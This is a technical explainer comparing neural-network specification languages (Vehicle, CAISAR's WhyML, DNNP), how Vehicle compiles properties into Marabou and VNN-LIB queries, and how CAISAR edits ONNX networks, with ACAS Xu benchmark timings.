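A `goal` is a statement to prove. `read_model` loads a network from a file, and `t` is the type of floating-point numbers. A dot marks an operation on these numbers, so `.<=` compares two of them while `<=` compares integers. Between statements, `->` means "implies". The two conditions after `forall v` limit the property to vectors of five numbers between 0 and 1. The operator `@@` applies a model to a vector, and square brackets look up an element. The last line requires the first outputs of the two networks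 to differ by at most 0.125.

This requirement is strong in that it covers every possible input, not just those near known examples. But it constrains only the first output, and even a version for all outputs would allow the predicted classes to differ, for the same reason that standard robustness does not imply classification robustness. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore distinguish equivalence of values from equivalence of predicted classes.

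The expression `second @@ (first @@ v)` passes the output of one network to another. The same notation works when a model is a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier.

WhyML offers a second style, which suits people who verify ordinary programs. They write a function and attach a contract to it, with conditions on the input after `requires` and on the result after `ensures`. Alberti and colleagues state the aircraft property $\phi_1$ in this way:

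```
let runP1 (i: input) : t
  requires { has_length i 5 /\ valid_input i }
  requires { intruder_distant_and_slow i }
  ensures  { result .<= (1500.0:t) }
= let j = normalize_input i in
  let o = (nn @@ j)[clear_of_conflict] in
  denormalize_output_t o
```

The body is $u\circ f\circ e$ written as a short program, so the limit of 1500 appears in its original units. `valid_input` is the natural place for the maximum distance that $\phi_1$ lacks. The definitions behind this function are harder to read. They give the output mean, about 7.51888, to fifty decimal places, apparently the exact value of the nearest double-precision number.

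### Robustness over a set of images

Cordeiro and colleagues wrote the same robustness property in both languages. It concerns MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The core of the Vehicle version looks like this, with `Real` for `Rat` and some argument orders corrected:

```
type Image = Tensor Real [28, 28]
type Label = Index 10

@network
mnist : Image -> Tensor Real [10]

@parameter
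epsilon : Real

@parameter(infer=True)
n : Nat

@dataset
images : Tensor Image [n]

@dataset
labels : Tensor Label [n]

advises : Image -> Label -> Bool
advises x i = forall j . j != i => mnist x ! i > mnist x ! j

robust : Image -> Label -> Bool
robust image label = forall perturbation .
  boundedByEpsilon perturbation and
  validImage (image + perturbation) =>
    advises (image + perturbation) label

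@property
robustness : Tensor Bool [n]
robustness = foreach i . robust (images ! i) (labels ! i)
```

The omitted definitions, `boundedByEpsilon` and `validImage`, limit each pixel's change to `epsilon` and each pixel's value to between 0 and 1. `@parameter` introduces a value that the user supplies at compile time, and `infer=True` lets the compiler find the number of images from the dataset. `@dataset` introduces data that the user also supplies at compile time because it is too large to write into the text. The last line uses `foreach` instead of `forall`, so the result is a separate verdict for each image.

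In CAISAR the central definition is a predicate, which is a function that returns true or false. With simpler variable names, it looks like this:

```
predicate robust (pixels: Feature.bounds)
                 (classes: Label.bounds)
                 (net: model) (eps: t)
                 (label: Label.t) (image: FeatureVector.t) =
  forall changed: FeatureVector.t.
    has_length changed (length image) ->
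    FeatureVector.valid pixels changed ->
    bounded_by_epsilon (changed - image) eps ->
    advises classes net changed label
```

The mathematics is the same, except that Vehicle's `forall` ranges over the change to the picture and CAISAR's over the changed picture. The main difference is in what the types record. In Vehicle, `Index 10` contains only the numbers 0 to 9, so looking up an eleventh score is a type error. According to the 2023 tutorial by Daggitt and colleagues, the type checker reports such lookups, as well as vectors that don't match the network's type. In CAISAR, a picture is a flat vector whose type does not include its length. The writer has to include the length and the bounds on labels as ordinary values and conditions. If the length is missing after a `forall`, the tool stops and requests it, according to CAISAR's 2025 release notes. A wrong length is still well typed,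 and the error appears only when the tool runs.

Both type systems distinguish labels from pictures, so both can catch swapped arguments. The Vehicle extract as Cordeiro and colleagues printed it has this mistake in the call to `advises`.

Neither type system protects against a dataset on the wrong scale. Suppose the file stores brightness from 0 to 255, while the specification accepts only pixels between 0 and 1. If an image has a pixel at 200, no small change can make it valid. The condition before the implication is then never true, so the property holds for that image whatever the network does. A verifier could therefore report that nearly every image is robust only because nobody divided the pixel values by 255.

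A Vehicle specification contains no file names. The user links each declaration to its file when running the compiler. This suits training, when the finished network does not exist yet. CAISAR's `read_model` and `read_dataset` take file names, but the writer can declare these as constants and supply the values on the command line. `read_dataset` requires a CSV file with one example per row and the label in the first column.

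CAISAR's version of WhyML includes functions that take other functions as arguments. Its library has `mapi`, which applies a given function to each element of a vector, and the `forall_` that goes through a dataset also takes a function. A predicate can take a network as an argument, as `robust` does, because a network is an object of type `model`. Cordeiro and colleagues describe WhyML as a first-order language, meaning one in which functions cannot be arguments, and suggest that this limits how freely definitions combine. CAISAR's version is less restricted than that, and its lack of dependent types is more noticeable in practice.

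In exchange, CAISAR's developers could build on a mature platform with an existing type checker and established ways to call many provers. Vehicle's developers had to write their own type checker, and their tool connects to far fewer verifiers. Vehicle's users see little of its dependent types beyond tensor sizes. Daggitt and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that the type system works mainly inside the compiler, where it helps with translation and error messages. Tensor sizes in the types are probably not reason enough to choose Vehicle for someone who only wants to try several verifiers on one network, but they matter more in long specifications that several people edit.

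### DNNP

In DNNP, the language of the DNNV framework, a property is a Python expression, and the surrounding file can use Python libraries to load an image or compute a bound. Cordeiro and colleagues criticize DNNP for its weak typing and lack of quantifiers, although published DNNP properties do begin with `Forall`. The complaint about quantifiers may concern how freely a writer can nest and combine them, since they are ordinary parts of any formula in Vehicle and WhyML.

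### What can be written but not checked

Some properties are easy to write but hard or impossible to pass to a verifier. For example, an engineer might require that for every current reading, there is some previous reading for which the car's controller leaves the velocity unchanged. In Vehicle, this property begins with `forall x . exists y .`, a pattern called alternating quantifiers, and is hardly longer than `safe`.

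A verifier can refute `safe` by finding one pair of readings for which it fails, but to refute the new property it would have to find an `x` and prove that none of the infinitely many values of `y` works. Marabou searches only for a single failing input, so Vehicle reports an error for the new property. CAISAR does not directly support alternating quantifiers either. Quantifiers over a fixed set, such as the ten labels in `advises`, avoid this problem because a compiler can write out the cases.

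The other common obstacle is a non-linear constraint. A constraint is linear if it only adds unknowns and multiplies them by constants. The car's `normalise` divides by 8, so it is linear. Some image programs divide every pixel by the brightest pixel in the picture, which is non-linear because it divides one unknown by another. Straight-line distance is also non-linear, because it squares the differences. The robustness texts above avoid this by limiting each pixel separately. A few recent verifiers accept polynomial constraints, as the 2026 paper notes, but most do not. Some Vehicle specifications run to more than 300 lines, so a useful error message has to identify where the non-linear step came from.

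The limits also depend on whether the specification is used for training, verification or proof. Daggitt and colleagues state in the 2025 paper that Vehicle can turn any well-typed specification into a training loss, given a suitable differentiable logic. An engineer could therefore train a network for a property with alternating quantifiers but be unable to verify that property in Vehicle. The verification backend accepts a quantifier inside the condition of an `if`, but the export to proof assistants should reject it with an error.

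Before version 2.0, CAISAR users could write properties of several networks, but the tool could not translate them into verifier queries, according to its release announcement. Since 2.0, it can translate certain patterns. Even so, every verifier that Alberti and colleagues tried on the 0.125 example timed out. The *2025 Scientific Report* (2026) from CEA-List, the French institute that develops CAISAR, acknowledges that current tools don't use the full richness of the specification languages.

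### Properties that depend on confidence

Robustness over a dataset covers only small regions around the pictures in that dataset. CAISAR 5.0, released on 19 December 2025, added robustness properties over a whole input domain, according to its release notes. The announcement from CAISAR (2025) lists them under "Confidence-based properties". CAISAR is written in OCaml, whose package index now lists version 6.0 of the tool.

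Confidence comes in because the simple global version is impossible to satisfy. Take a picture that the network classifies as a 7 and change it gradually into one that it classifies as a 9. Somewhere along the way the answer changes, and two pictures on either side of that point can be as similar as one likes. Any network that gives more than one answer therefore violates the property. The confidence-based version excuses these cases by requiring stability only where the network is sure of its answer:

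$$\forall x,x'.\ \ \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\ \wedge\ \text{conf}(f(x))\ge\kappa\ \implies\ \text{class}(f(x))=\text{class}(f(x'))$$

Here $\text{conf}$ is the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class and $\kappa$ is a threshold such as 0.9. Both $x$ and $x'$ are unknown, so a verifier has to reason about two runs of the network at once.

The usual conversion from scores to probabilities uses exponentials, which makes the confidence condition non-linear. A linear condition on the scores can replace it. If the winning class has a probability of at least $\kappa$, its score must exceed every other score by at least $\ln(\kappa/(1-\kappa))$, which is about 2.2 for $\kappa=0.9$. A proof for all inputs with that lead therefore covers every input with at least 90% confidence, but it also covers many with less. With ten classes, for example, a winner that leads each of its nine rivals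 by exactly this margin has a probability of only 50%. The linear condition is thus stricter than the original, and a network may fail it at inputs where it is not very confident.

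## How does Vehicle turn a specification into verifier queries?

The car's property `safe` covers every pair of sensor readings in metres, and it treats the controller as a function. A Marabou query is only a list of linear inequalities over the network's numbered inputs (`x0`, `x1`) and outputs (`y0`, `y1`). Before Marabou can start, Vehicle's compiler has to remove everything else, including `forall`, the helper functions, the call to `controller` and the use of metres.

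Most of the compiler's work comes from relating readings in metres to the network's inputs. General-purpose logic solvers, which read a format called SMT-LIB, allow any number of extra variables. For these solvers, the compiler could add a variable for each reading in metres, state the equation linking it to the network's input, and leave the algebra to the solver. VNN-LIB doesn't allow such variables, because most network verifiers push whole regions of inputs through the network and have no place for other unknowns, so the compiler has to do the algebra itself. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024, since revised) gives an algorithm for this that produces VNN-LIB 2.0. The 2025 paper on Vehicle by Daggitt and colleagues describes the compilation to Marabou queries more briefly.

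### From "for all" to a search

The compiler first negates the `forall` statement, so that Marabou can search for a pair of readings that breaks it. Let $c$ be the current reading and $p$ the previous one, both in metres. The negation of "if A then B" is "A and not B", which gives

$$\exists c,p.\ \ \text{safeInput}(c,p)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{safeOutput}(c,p)$$

Next the compiler evaluates the definitions away. It runs the specification like a program in which the unknown readings remain symbols, a technique called normalisation by evaluation. The names `safeInput`, `safeOutput`, `normalise`, `change` and `predicted` all disappear, and what remains is one long formula about the network $f$:

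$$|c|\le 3.25\ \wedge\ |p|\le 3.25\ \wedge\ \neg\left(-1.25<f\!\left(\tfrac{c+4}{8},\tfrac{p+4}{8}\right)+2c-p<1.25\right)$$

The compiler then moves the "not" inwards until it reaches the individual comparisons. "Not (A and B)" becomes "not A, or not B", and "not less than" becomes "at least". The last part of the formula turns into two forbidden cases:

$$f(\ldots)+2c-p\ge 1.25\qquad\text{or}\qquad f(\ldots)+2c-p\le -1.25$$

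The compiler removes an `if` in a similar way. Suppose the upper limit were 1.25 when the current reading is positive and 1 otherwise. The compiler would rewrite the upper forbidden case as "the reading is positive and the sum is at least 1.25, or the reading is not positive and the sum is at least 1".

### Replacing metres with network inputs

The formula still contains a call to the network. The compiler introduces the variables $x_0$ and $x_1$ for the network's inputs and $y_0$ for its output, and writes $y_0$ where the call stood. It also records what the inputs have to equal:

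$$x_0=\frac{c+4}{8}\qquad\qquad x_1=\frac{p+4}{8}$$

Both kinds of variable now appear side by side. To get rid of the readings, the compiler solves these equations for them:

$$c=8x_0-4\qquad\qquad p=8x_1-4$$

and substitutes the results everywhere. The limits of ±3.25 metres turn into the bounds 0.09375 and 0.90625 found earlier, and the predicted position becomes

$$2c-p=2(8x_0-4)-(8x_1-4)=16x_0-8x_1-4$$

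The forbidden cases are therefore $y_0+16x_0-8x_1-4\ge 1.25$ and $y_0+16x_0-8x_1-4\le -1.25$. Moving the 4 to the other side completes the first query:

```
x0 >= 0.09375
x0 <= 0.90625
x1 >= 0.09375
x1 <= 0.90625
y0 + 16 x0 - 8 x1 >= 5.25
```

The second query has the same first four lines and ends with

```
y0 + 16 x0 - 8 x1 <= 2.75
```

The four bounds match the queries printed in the 2025 paper, and the last line of each query follows from the derivation. Together the two queries describe the network property $\Xi$ that the linking lemma requires, so nobody had to devise it by hand. The safe range has moved from [−1.25, 1.25] to [2.75, 5.25] because `normalise` adds 4 to each reading before dividing. Someone converting the query by hand could easily rescale the readings but forget this shift.

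The car example had no embedding function in 2022, so the queries Daggitt and colleagues printed that year still had bounds of ±3.25. They chose Marabou as their first verifier because the last line of each query combines inputs with an output. They wrote that verifiers based on interval arithmetic or abstract interpretation could only handle properties that map a region of inputs to a region of outputs.

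The compiler has to solve for the input to the embedding function $e$, but it can leave the unembedding function $u$ as it is, because $u$ acts on the network's outputs, which are allowed in the query. For the aircraft property $\phi_1$, it would write $373.94992\,y_0+7.51888$ wherever the specification refers to the score in its original units.

### When the equations are less convenient

Each of the car's equations contains only one unknown reading. Often several unknowns share an equation. Daggitt and colleagues use the example of a network that receives the sum and the difference of two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$:

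$$x_0=a+b\qquad\qquad x_1=a-b$$

Gaussian elimination combines such equations to eliminate the unknowns one at a time. Adding the two gives $x_0+x_1=2a$, so $a$ is half of $x_0+x_1$. Substituting this into the first equation shows that $b$ is half of $x_0-x_1$. The conditions $a>0$ and $b>0$ then become $x_0+x_1>0$ and $x_0-x_1>0$, which involve only the network's inputs.

This works if there are enough equations. A program that shrinks a photograph may replace neighbouring pixels by their average, so that one network input stands for several unknown pixels. Take two pixels $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, and a network that receives $x=(a+b)/2$. The equation gives $a=2x-b$, but there is no second equation to determine $b$. Only inequalities are left:

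$$0\le b\le 1\qquad\qquad 0\le 2x-b\le 1$$

Fourier-Motzkin elimination deals with this case. It sorts the inequalities into lower and upper bounds on $b$. Here the lower bounds are $0$ and $2x-1$, and the upper bounds are $1$ and $2x$. A suitable $b$ exists exactly when no lower bound is greater than an upper bound, so the method pairs every lower bound with every upper bound:

$$0\le 1\qquad 0\le 2x\qquad 2x-1\le 1\qquad 2x-1\le 2x$$

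The first and last of these always hold, and the other two require $x$ to lie between 0 and 1. This step eliminates the unknown pixel without losing or approximating anything. However, it pairs every lower bound with every upper bound, so ten of each produce a hundred new inequalities, and the elimination of the next unknown has to start from those.

The published descriptions of Vehicle differ here. The 2025 paper names both Gaussian and Fourier-Motzkin elimination. The algorithm in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* instead uses a replaceable equation solver and stops with an error if that solver finds no equation for an unknown, so it would reject the averaged pixels. Replacing the solver with a more powerful one allows more embedding functions. With a solver for linear equations, $e$ can only scale, shift and combine its inputs, while a solver for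 quadratic equations would also allow squares.

Daggitt and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first published one of its kind. They write that DNNV and CAISAR avoid the problem by offering ready-made templates or restricting what users can express, and that neither tool can handle more than one application of one network. That last claim seems too strong for CAISAR, which has been able to translate some properties that involve several networks since version 2.0.

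### A tree of queries

A single query can only establish whether a solution exists, so the compiler often needs several queries and a rule for combining the answers. It stores them as a tree whose inner nodes are "and" or "or" and whose leaves hold the queries. What it does with a property depends on the quantifiers:

| Quantifiers | Example | How the verifier settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Only "exists" | $\exists x.\ f(x)\ge 7$ | A solution proves the property |
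| Only "for all" | $\forall x.\ f(x)\ge 7$ | Search for $f(x)<7$; if there is no solution, the property holds |
| Both, side by side | $(\forall x.\ f(x)\ge 0)\wedge(\exists x.\ f(x)\ge 5)$ | Separate searches, joined by "and" |
| One inside the other | $\forall y.\ \exists x.\ f(x)=y$ | The compiler reports an error |

The property `safe` is of the "for all" kind, so it holds if neither of its two queries has a solution. Suppose an engineer also wants to know that the controller is capable of a firm correction, and adds that for some pair of valid readings its output exceeds 1. That requirement needs a third query, and the tree becomes:

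```
and
├── neither query 1 nor query 2 has a solution
└── query 3 has a solution
```

When the user requests verification, Vehicle goes through the tree, runs Marabou on the queries and records each outcome. If Marabou finds no solution to query 1 but times out on query 2, `safe` remains undecided. A solution to either query refutes `safe` immediately.

Alternatives within a property multiply, as with the Yes/No inputs earlier. The newer algorithm limits this by merging alternatives in which the unknowns have the same solution. Both of the car's forbidden cases have the solution $c=8x_0-4$ and $p=8x_1-4$, and VNN-LIB allows "or" inside an assertion. The car should therefore need only one VNN-LIB query, while Marabou's format needs two.

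### Bringing a counterexample back to metres

Suppose Marabou finds a solution to the first query with $x_0=0.75$, $x_1=0.5$ and $y_0=-2.5$. It satisfies the last line, because

$$-2.5+16\times0.75-8\times0.5=5.5\ge 5.25$$

An engineer can do little with these numbers. Vehicle converts them with the equations that it used to remove the readings:

$$c=8\times0.75-4=2\qquad\qquad p=8\times0.5-4=0$$

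The car was on the centre line at the previous reading and is now 2 metres from it. The same movement again would put it 4 metres from the centre, which is off the road. The specification requires a change in velocity between −5.25 and −2.75, so the network's output of −2.5 is too weak. In metres, the sum that the specification limits is $-2.5+2\times2-0=1.5$, which exceeds the upper limit of 1.25 by 0.25, the same amount as in the query.

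If Fourier-Motzkin elimination removed an unknown, no equation fixes its value, but any value between its bounds will do. For an averaged pixel of $x=0.3$, $b$ can be anything from 0 to 0.6. Choosing $b=0.2$ makes $a$ equal to 0.4.

The queries and the negated specification are equisatisfiable, meaning that if either has a solution, so does the other. Apart from rounding, every counterexample therefore corresponds to a possible pair of readings. An interval in the specification may cause spurious counterexamples, but the compiler's algebra adds no more.

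The conversion is only as accurate as the embedding function in the specification, so the doubtful divisor in the aircraft tutorial affected the reported speed.

### Images and other large inputs

Solving for each unknown separately is fine for two sensor readings, but it can be very slow for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, because the work in ordinary Gaussian elimination grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. For 784 pixels, it takes about 480 million steps.

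The compiler avoids most of this by treating a picture as one object for as long as it can. The robustness specification applies the network to `image + perturbation`. If $X$ is the network's whole input, this gives one equation between pictures, which the compiler solves in a single step:

$$\text{perturbation}=X-\text{image}$$

The compiler can then substitute the result everywhere. The picture in the dataset is known, so the limit on each pixel's change becomes a lower and upper bound on the corresponding element of $X$. If the compiler finds no equation for the whole picture, it tries each row separately, and then individual pixels if that fails too.

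A second optimisation removes repeated calls to the network. The car specification computes `change` once, but the chained comparison `-1.25 < change + predicted < 1.25` is short for two comparisons, and each contains its own call to `controller` after the compiler evaluates the definitions. The compiler merges the two calls because their inputs are equal. Otherwise, the verifier would have to analyse two copies of the network, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of copies.

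Two calls can be the same even if their text differs. For example, `f u` and `f v` are the same call if another line of the specification states that `u == v`. The compiler therefore looks for duplicates only after eliminating the unknowns, when it can follow all the equations between network inputs. It also compares rows and single elements, since two pictures are equal if all their rows are. In the paper's main example, this reduces four calls to two. Monotonicity compares the network's outputs for two different inputs, so both calls have to stay.

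Daggitt and colleagues measured compilation time on an Intel Core i7 processor with 32 GiB of memory, averaging over ten runs. Compiling all ten ACAS Xu properties took 0.47 seconds and produced 42 queries. For robustness and monotonicity, they varied the number of inputs from 100 to 6,000, and compilation time grew in proportion. No compiler could avoid this growth, since the query has to list bounds for every input. When they forced the compiler to work element by element, compiling the robustness property quickly became impractical, even for fairly small networks.

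These figures exclude the time spent on type-checking, which users also have to wait for, and on verification itself. The experiment also stopped well short of the input sizes of many image networks. The 2025 paper attributes the compiler's complexity to networks with tens of thousands of inputs and outputs, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. The linear trend up to 6,000 makes good performance at that size plausible, but the experiment did not test it. All three specifications are also of the favourable kind. In the worst case, the compiler must solve for every element separately, which remains infeasible for large inputs.

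### Explaining why a specification is rejected

Vehicle makes properties easier to write and read, and it generates the queries, but, as Daggitt and colleagues state in the 2025 paper, it does not enlarge the class of properties that Marabou can verify. Marabou still has to be able to handle every query in the tree. Vehicle's language can express properties that don't meet this requirement, so the compiler has to reject some specifications that contain no mistake. The engineer then needs to know which part of the specification to change.

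A compiler could expand all definitions and then look for features the verifier does not support. This would find every unsupported feature but lose track of where in the specification each one came from. Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues (2023), in *Compiling Higher-Order Specifications to SMT Solvers*, collected examples of unhelpful messages from existing tools. Z3, a widely used logic solver, reported that a test file contained non-linear arithmetic but did not identify the multiplication responsible. F*, a programming language with built-in verification, suggested raising resource limits when given alternating quantifiers, which would not have helped.

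Their own method uses the type checker. An ordinary type checker works out that `2 * x` is a number and that `x <= 3` is true or false. Vehicle runs the same checker a second time with more detailed types. Every number now also carries one of three labels: constant, linear or non-linear. The built-in operations get new types that say how the labels combine:

- A number written in the text is constant, and a variable introduced by `forall` or `exists` is linear.
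- A sum takes the higher of its two labels, in the order constant, linear, non-linear.
- Multiplying by a constant leaves the other label unchanged.
- Multiplying two linear expressions gives a non-linear one.

The car's $2c-p$ is therefore still linear, while $c\times c$ is not. True-or-false expressions have a second label for their quantifiers. This label is one of the four kinds from the table, or a fifth kind if the expression has no quantifiers. `not` swaps "for all" and "exists". Putting `forall` in front of an expression that contains `exists` gives the label "alternating". A quantifier over a fixed list of positions leaves the label unchanged.

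The labels make it possible to follow a problem through function calls. Consider this specification for a network with one input and one output, adapted from the paper:

```
inRange : Real -> Bool
inRange y = exists x . f x == y

surjective : Bool
surjective = forall y . inRange y
```

The function `inRange` causes no error on its own, and neither does `inRange 0 and inRange 1`. Only `surjective` alternates quantifiers, but its own line contains just a `forall`, because the `exists` comes from `inRange`. In a long file, the two definitions may be hundreds of lines apart, so Vehicle stores with each label a record of how it arose. The error message gives the position of the inner `exists`, the call to `inRange` that brought it in, and the outer `forall` with which it conflicts. For a non-linear constraint, the message traces both sides of the multiplication back to their variables.

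Users don't write these labels. The checker inserts an unknown for each one and solves for it, as it would for any missing type. If a function's definition doesn't determine a label, the label stays open until the function is called. For `square y = y * y`, the checker records only that a constant input gives a constant result and a linear input gives a non-linear one, so `square 3` is acceptable but `square x` is not. Leaving labels open also lets the checker analyse a library before anyone has written a specification that uses it.

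The analysis is cautious and can flag conditions that would compile. For example, `[x * x, 0] ! 1 <= 1` builds a list of two numbers and looks up the one in position 1. That number is 0, so the condition is trivially true, but the checker labels it non-linear because of the unused $x\times x$. Daggitt and colleagues discuss running the analysis either before compilation or only after compilation has failed. The first option rejects a few specifications that could have compiled. The second accepts every specification the compiler can handle, but the explanation is occasionally wrong. The 2025 paper presents the analysis as a way to explain errors, which fits the second option. That seems the better choice for a working engineer, since an inaccurate message about a specification that really has failed does less harm than the rejection of a good one. Daggitt and colleagues support the quality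 of the messages with examples but did not test them with users.

### One checker for three backends

All of Vehicle's backends now rely on re-running the type checker. In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues explain how the compiler's source code makes this easy. The data structure that holds a specification does not fix the set of built-in operations. To add an analysis, a developer provides a new set of operations, a rule that translates the standard ones into it, and a type for each. The checker, including the difficult part that solves for unknown types, stays the same. The overview diagram in the 2025 paper shows five uses of the checker.

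The verification backend uses the technique to trace non-linear constraints and alternating quantifiers. The training backend uses it to separate the parts of a property that can become a differentiable loss from those that only describe where to look for inputs. The export to proof assistants uses it to determine which true-or-false expressions the proof assistant can compute. In each case, the engineer's specification stays the same and keeps the plain types `Real` and `Bool`.

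## How does CAISAR reach many verifiers from one text?

CAISAR can keep a property in its original units and build the arithmetic it needs into a copy of the network. The verifier then receives an ordinary network file and an ordinary query, so its developers don't have to change anything. Vehicle instead leaves the network file unchanged and rewrites the property until it mentions only the network's own inputs and outputs.

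### From WhyML to a query

Alberti and colleagues built CAISAR on Why3, an existing platform that turns annotated programs into logical goals, simplifies those goals in small steps and sends them to different provers. To support machine learning, they mainly added a way to compute with vectors, datasets and models, and a format for holding the models.

CAISAR first interprets the specification, evaluating everything in it that has a known value. For example, if the specification states robustness for a dataset of three pictures with 784 pixels each, CAISAR reads the file and replaces the statement about the dataset with statements about three known pictures. It also replaces each unknown picture with 784 unknown numbers, so the difference between two pictures becomes 784 subtractions. CAISAR therefore has to know the length of every vector in advance.

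CAISAR next applies general simplifications, then makes changes for the chosen verifier, such as the negation that Marabou needs. A component called a printer writes the result in the verifier's format. Why3 then runs the verifier and reports the answer.

CAISAR handles the models separately. An ONNX file describes a network as a graph, in which each node performs one operation on tensors and the arrows show where its inputs come from. CAISAR reads this file into a similar graph format of its own, the Neural Intermediate Representation (NIR). Each NIR node records its operation, the shapes of its inputs and outputs, and the type of number. NIR covers only some of the operators in ONNX, which had 193 when Alberti and colleagues were writing. CAISAR can also edit a network in NIR and write it back to an ONNX file.

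### Moving part of the property into the network

Alberti and colleagues explain the editing with two small networks. $nn_1$ has one input and one output, and $nn_2$ has two inputs and one output. The property is

$$\forall x_0,x_1,\varepsilon.\ \ H(x_0,x_1,\varepsilon)\implies nn_2\big(nn_1(x_1),\,x_1+\varepsilon\big)+nn_1(x_0)>0$$

where $H$ sets bounds on the three unknowns. The original VNN-LIB cannot express this. The property involves two networks, passes the output of one to the other, and adds $\varepsilon$ to a number before a network receives it.

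ONNX has operators for all of these steps. CAISAR therefore builds a new network, $nn_3$, that takes $x_0$, $x_1$ and $\varepsilon$ as inputs and computes the whole left side of the inequality. The table shows each step of the calculation for made-up networks $nn_1(x)=\max(0,2x-1)$ and $nn_2(a,b)=\max(0,b-a)$, with $x_0=0.8$, $x_1=0.7$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Part of $nn_3$ | What it computes | Value |
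|---|---|---|
| Three Gather nodes | pick out $x_0$, $x_1$ and $\varepsilon$ from the input | 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 |
| A copy of $nn_1$ | $nn_1(x_1)$ | 0.4 |
| Add | $x_1+\varepsilon$ | 0.8 |
| Concat | joins the last two results into one list | (0.4, 0.8) |
| A copy of $nn_2$ | $nn_2(0.4,\,0.8)$ | 0.4 |
| Another copy of $nn_1$ | $nn_1(x_0)$ | 0.6 |
| Add | the sum | 1.0 |

The property is now much simpler:

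$$\forall x_0,x_1,\varepsilon.\ \ H(x_0,x_1,\varepsilon)\implies nn_3(x_0,x_1,\varepsilon)>0$$

If $H$ limits $x_0$ and $x_1$ to between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ to between −0.1 and 0.1, the query has seven lines:

```
(assert (>= X0 0.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= X1 0.0))
(assert (<= X1 1.0))
(assert (>= X2 -0.1))
(assert (<= X2 0.1))
(assert (<= Y0 0.0))
```

For the made-up networks, a verifier could return the counterexample $x_0=x_1=\varepsilon=0$, where the sum is 0. It is already in the terms of the original property, so nobody has to convert it.

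CAISAR searches the formula for terms that VNN-LIB does not support, starting with the outermost. If it can translate a term into NIR nodes, it adds them to the graph and replaces the term in the formula with the new network's output. The method covers simple linear arithmetic and the application of one network to the output of another. ONNX also has an operator for conditionals, but Alberti and colleagues leave it out because few verifiers accept it. They consider it an open question how much of a specification belongs inside the network.

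VNN-LIB 2.0 should be able to express this example without a merged network. A query could declare the two networks separately, require one input of $nn_2$ to equal the output of $nn_1$, and bound $\varepsilon$, the difference between $nn_2$'s other input and $x_1$. The editing remains useful for the many verifiers that handle only one network at a time.

### Two ways to deal with units

CAISAR handles normalisation with the same editing. For the aircraft property $\phi_1$, the new network takes the distance in its original units. Its first nodes normalise the distance and its last nodes convert the score back, so the query can use the property's own limits.

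Vehicle would solve equations to remove the original distance from the query. CAISAR doesn't need to solve any, which helps when a program averages two neighbouring pixels into one network input. Vehicle has to use Fourier-Motzkin elimination for this or reject the specification, while in principle CAISAR only has to add a node that computes the average. However, the unknowns stay in CAISAR's query, so if a program shrinks a photograph of a million pixels to 784 numbers, the verifier has to search over a million inputs instead of 784.

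Editing the network can also let more verifiers check a property. The car's property limits a sum of the network's output and two sensor readings, a combination some verifiers cannot handle. If the edited network computes that sum, the property becomes a limit on one output.

However, the verifier then checks a file that nobody deploys, which is the objection Roy and colleagues raise against merged networks. In the running system, ordinary code performs the normalisation, and the proof can succeed even if that code is wrong. CAISAR can save the generated network, so engineers can at least run it and the deployed system on the same inputs and compare the results.

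### The supported tools

The 2025 version of CAISAR supports nine tools, including four neural network verifiers (Marabou, PyRAT, nnenum and α,β-CROWN) and SAVer, a verifier for support vector machines. It also supports the general-purpose logic solvers Alt-Ergo, cvc5 and Z3, for which it translates the network itself into SMT-LIB formulas.

The ninth tool, AIMOS, tests models but does not prove properties of them. It changes inputs in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output and checks whether it does. Girard-Satabin and colleagues used it in 2022 to test whether the 45 ACAS Xu networks respond symmetrically to mirrored situations. The networks gave the expected answer in 89.7% of the cases where the original advice was "clear of conflict", and in at least 95.3% of the cases for each of the four kinds of turn.

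The user selects a tool with the `--prover` option and can run the same file with another. According to CAISAR's documentation by Girard-Satabin and colleagues, adding a tool requires a file that describes which theories the tool supports and how to read its output, plus a configuration entry with its name and command line. Some tools also need a new printer. Most network verifiers read ONNX and VNN-LIB, so much of this work can be reused. CAISAR was originally meant to choose the tool itself, but Alberti and colleagues describe the necessary heuristics as still in development.

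### Ten aircraft properties in two versions

Alberti and colleagues tested the editing on the ten ACAS Xu properties, checking each on one network. They wrote every property twice, once with normalised values and once in the original units, and averaged the times over three runs. They used PyRAT, nnenum, and Marabou through both its command-line program and its Python interface, maraboupy. They did not test α,β-CROWN, although CAISAR supports it.

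Normalised queries need no editing, so the difference between the two versions shows the overhead of editing. In the table, times are in seconds, and "cex" means the tool reported a counterexample.

| Property | PyRAT, normalised | PyRAT, original units | nnenum, normalised | nnenum, original units | maraboupy, original units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi_1$ | proof, 8 | proof, 11 | proof, 4 | proof, 4 | timeout |
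| $\phi_2$ | proof, 19 | proof, 38 | proof, 4 | crash | timeout |
| $\phi_3$ | timeout | timeout | proof, 4 | proof, 4 | timeout |
| $\phi_4$ | proof, 25 | timeout | proof, 4 | proof, 4 | cex, 4 |
| $\phi_5$ | timeout | timeout | proof, 4 | proof, 5 | cex, 5 |
| $\phi_6$ | proof, 156 | timeout | proof, 7 | crash | timeout |
| $\phi_7$ | timeout | timeout | cex, 119 | crash | timeout |
| $\phi_8$ | timeout | timeout | cex, 4 | cex, 4 | timeout |
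| $\phi_9$ | proof, 61 | timeout | proof, 6 | proof, 9 | cex, 5 |
| $\phi_{10}$ | proof, 13 | timeout | proof, 4 | proof, 5 | cex, 245 |

Alberti and colleagues write that the editing preserves PyRAT's outcome for all properties. PyRAT's answers never conflict, but it proves six properties in normalised form and only two in the original units. The other four, $\phi_4$, $\phi_6$, $\phi_9$ and $\phi_{10}$, time out. PyRAT usually stopped after a little over four minutes, so $\phi_{10}$, which took 13 seconds in normalised form, takes at least 18 times as long in the original units.

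nnenum coped much better. It gave the same answer for seven properties, at nearly the same speed, and crashed on the other three. Alberti and colleagues attribute the crashes to a known bug in the part of nnenum that reads ONNX files.

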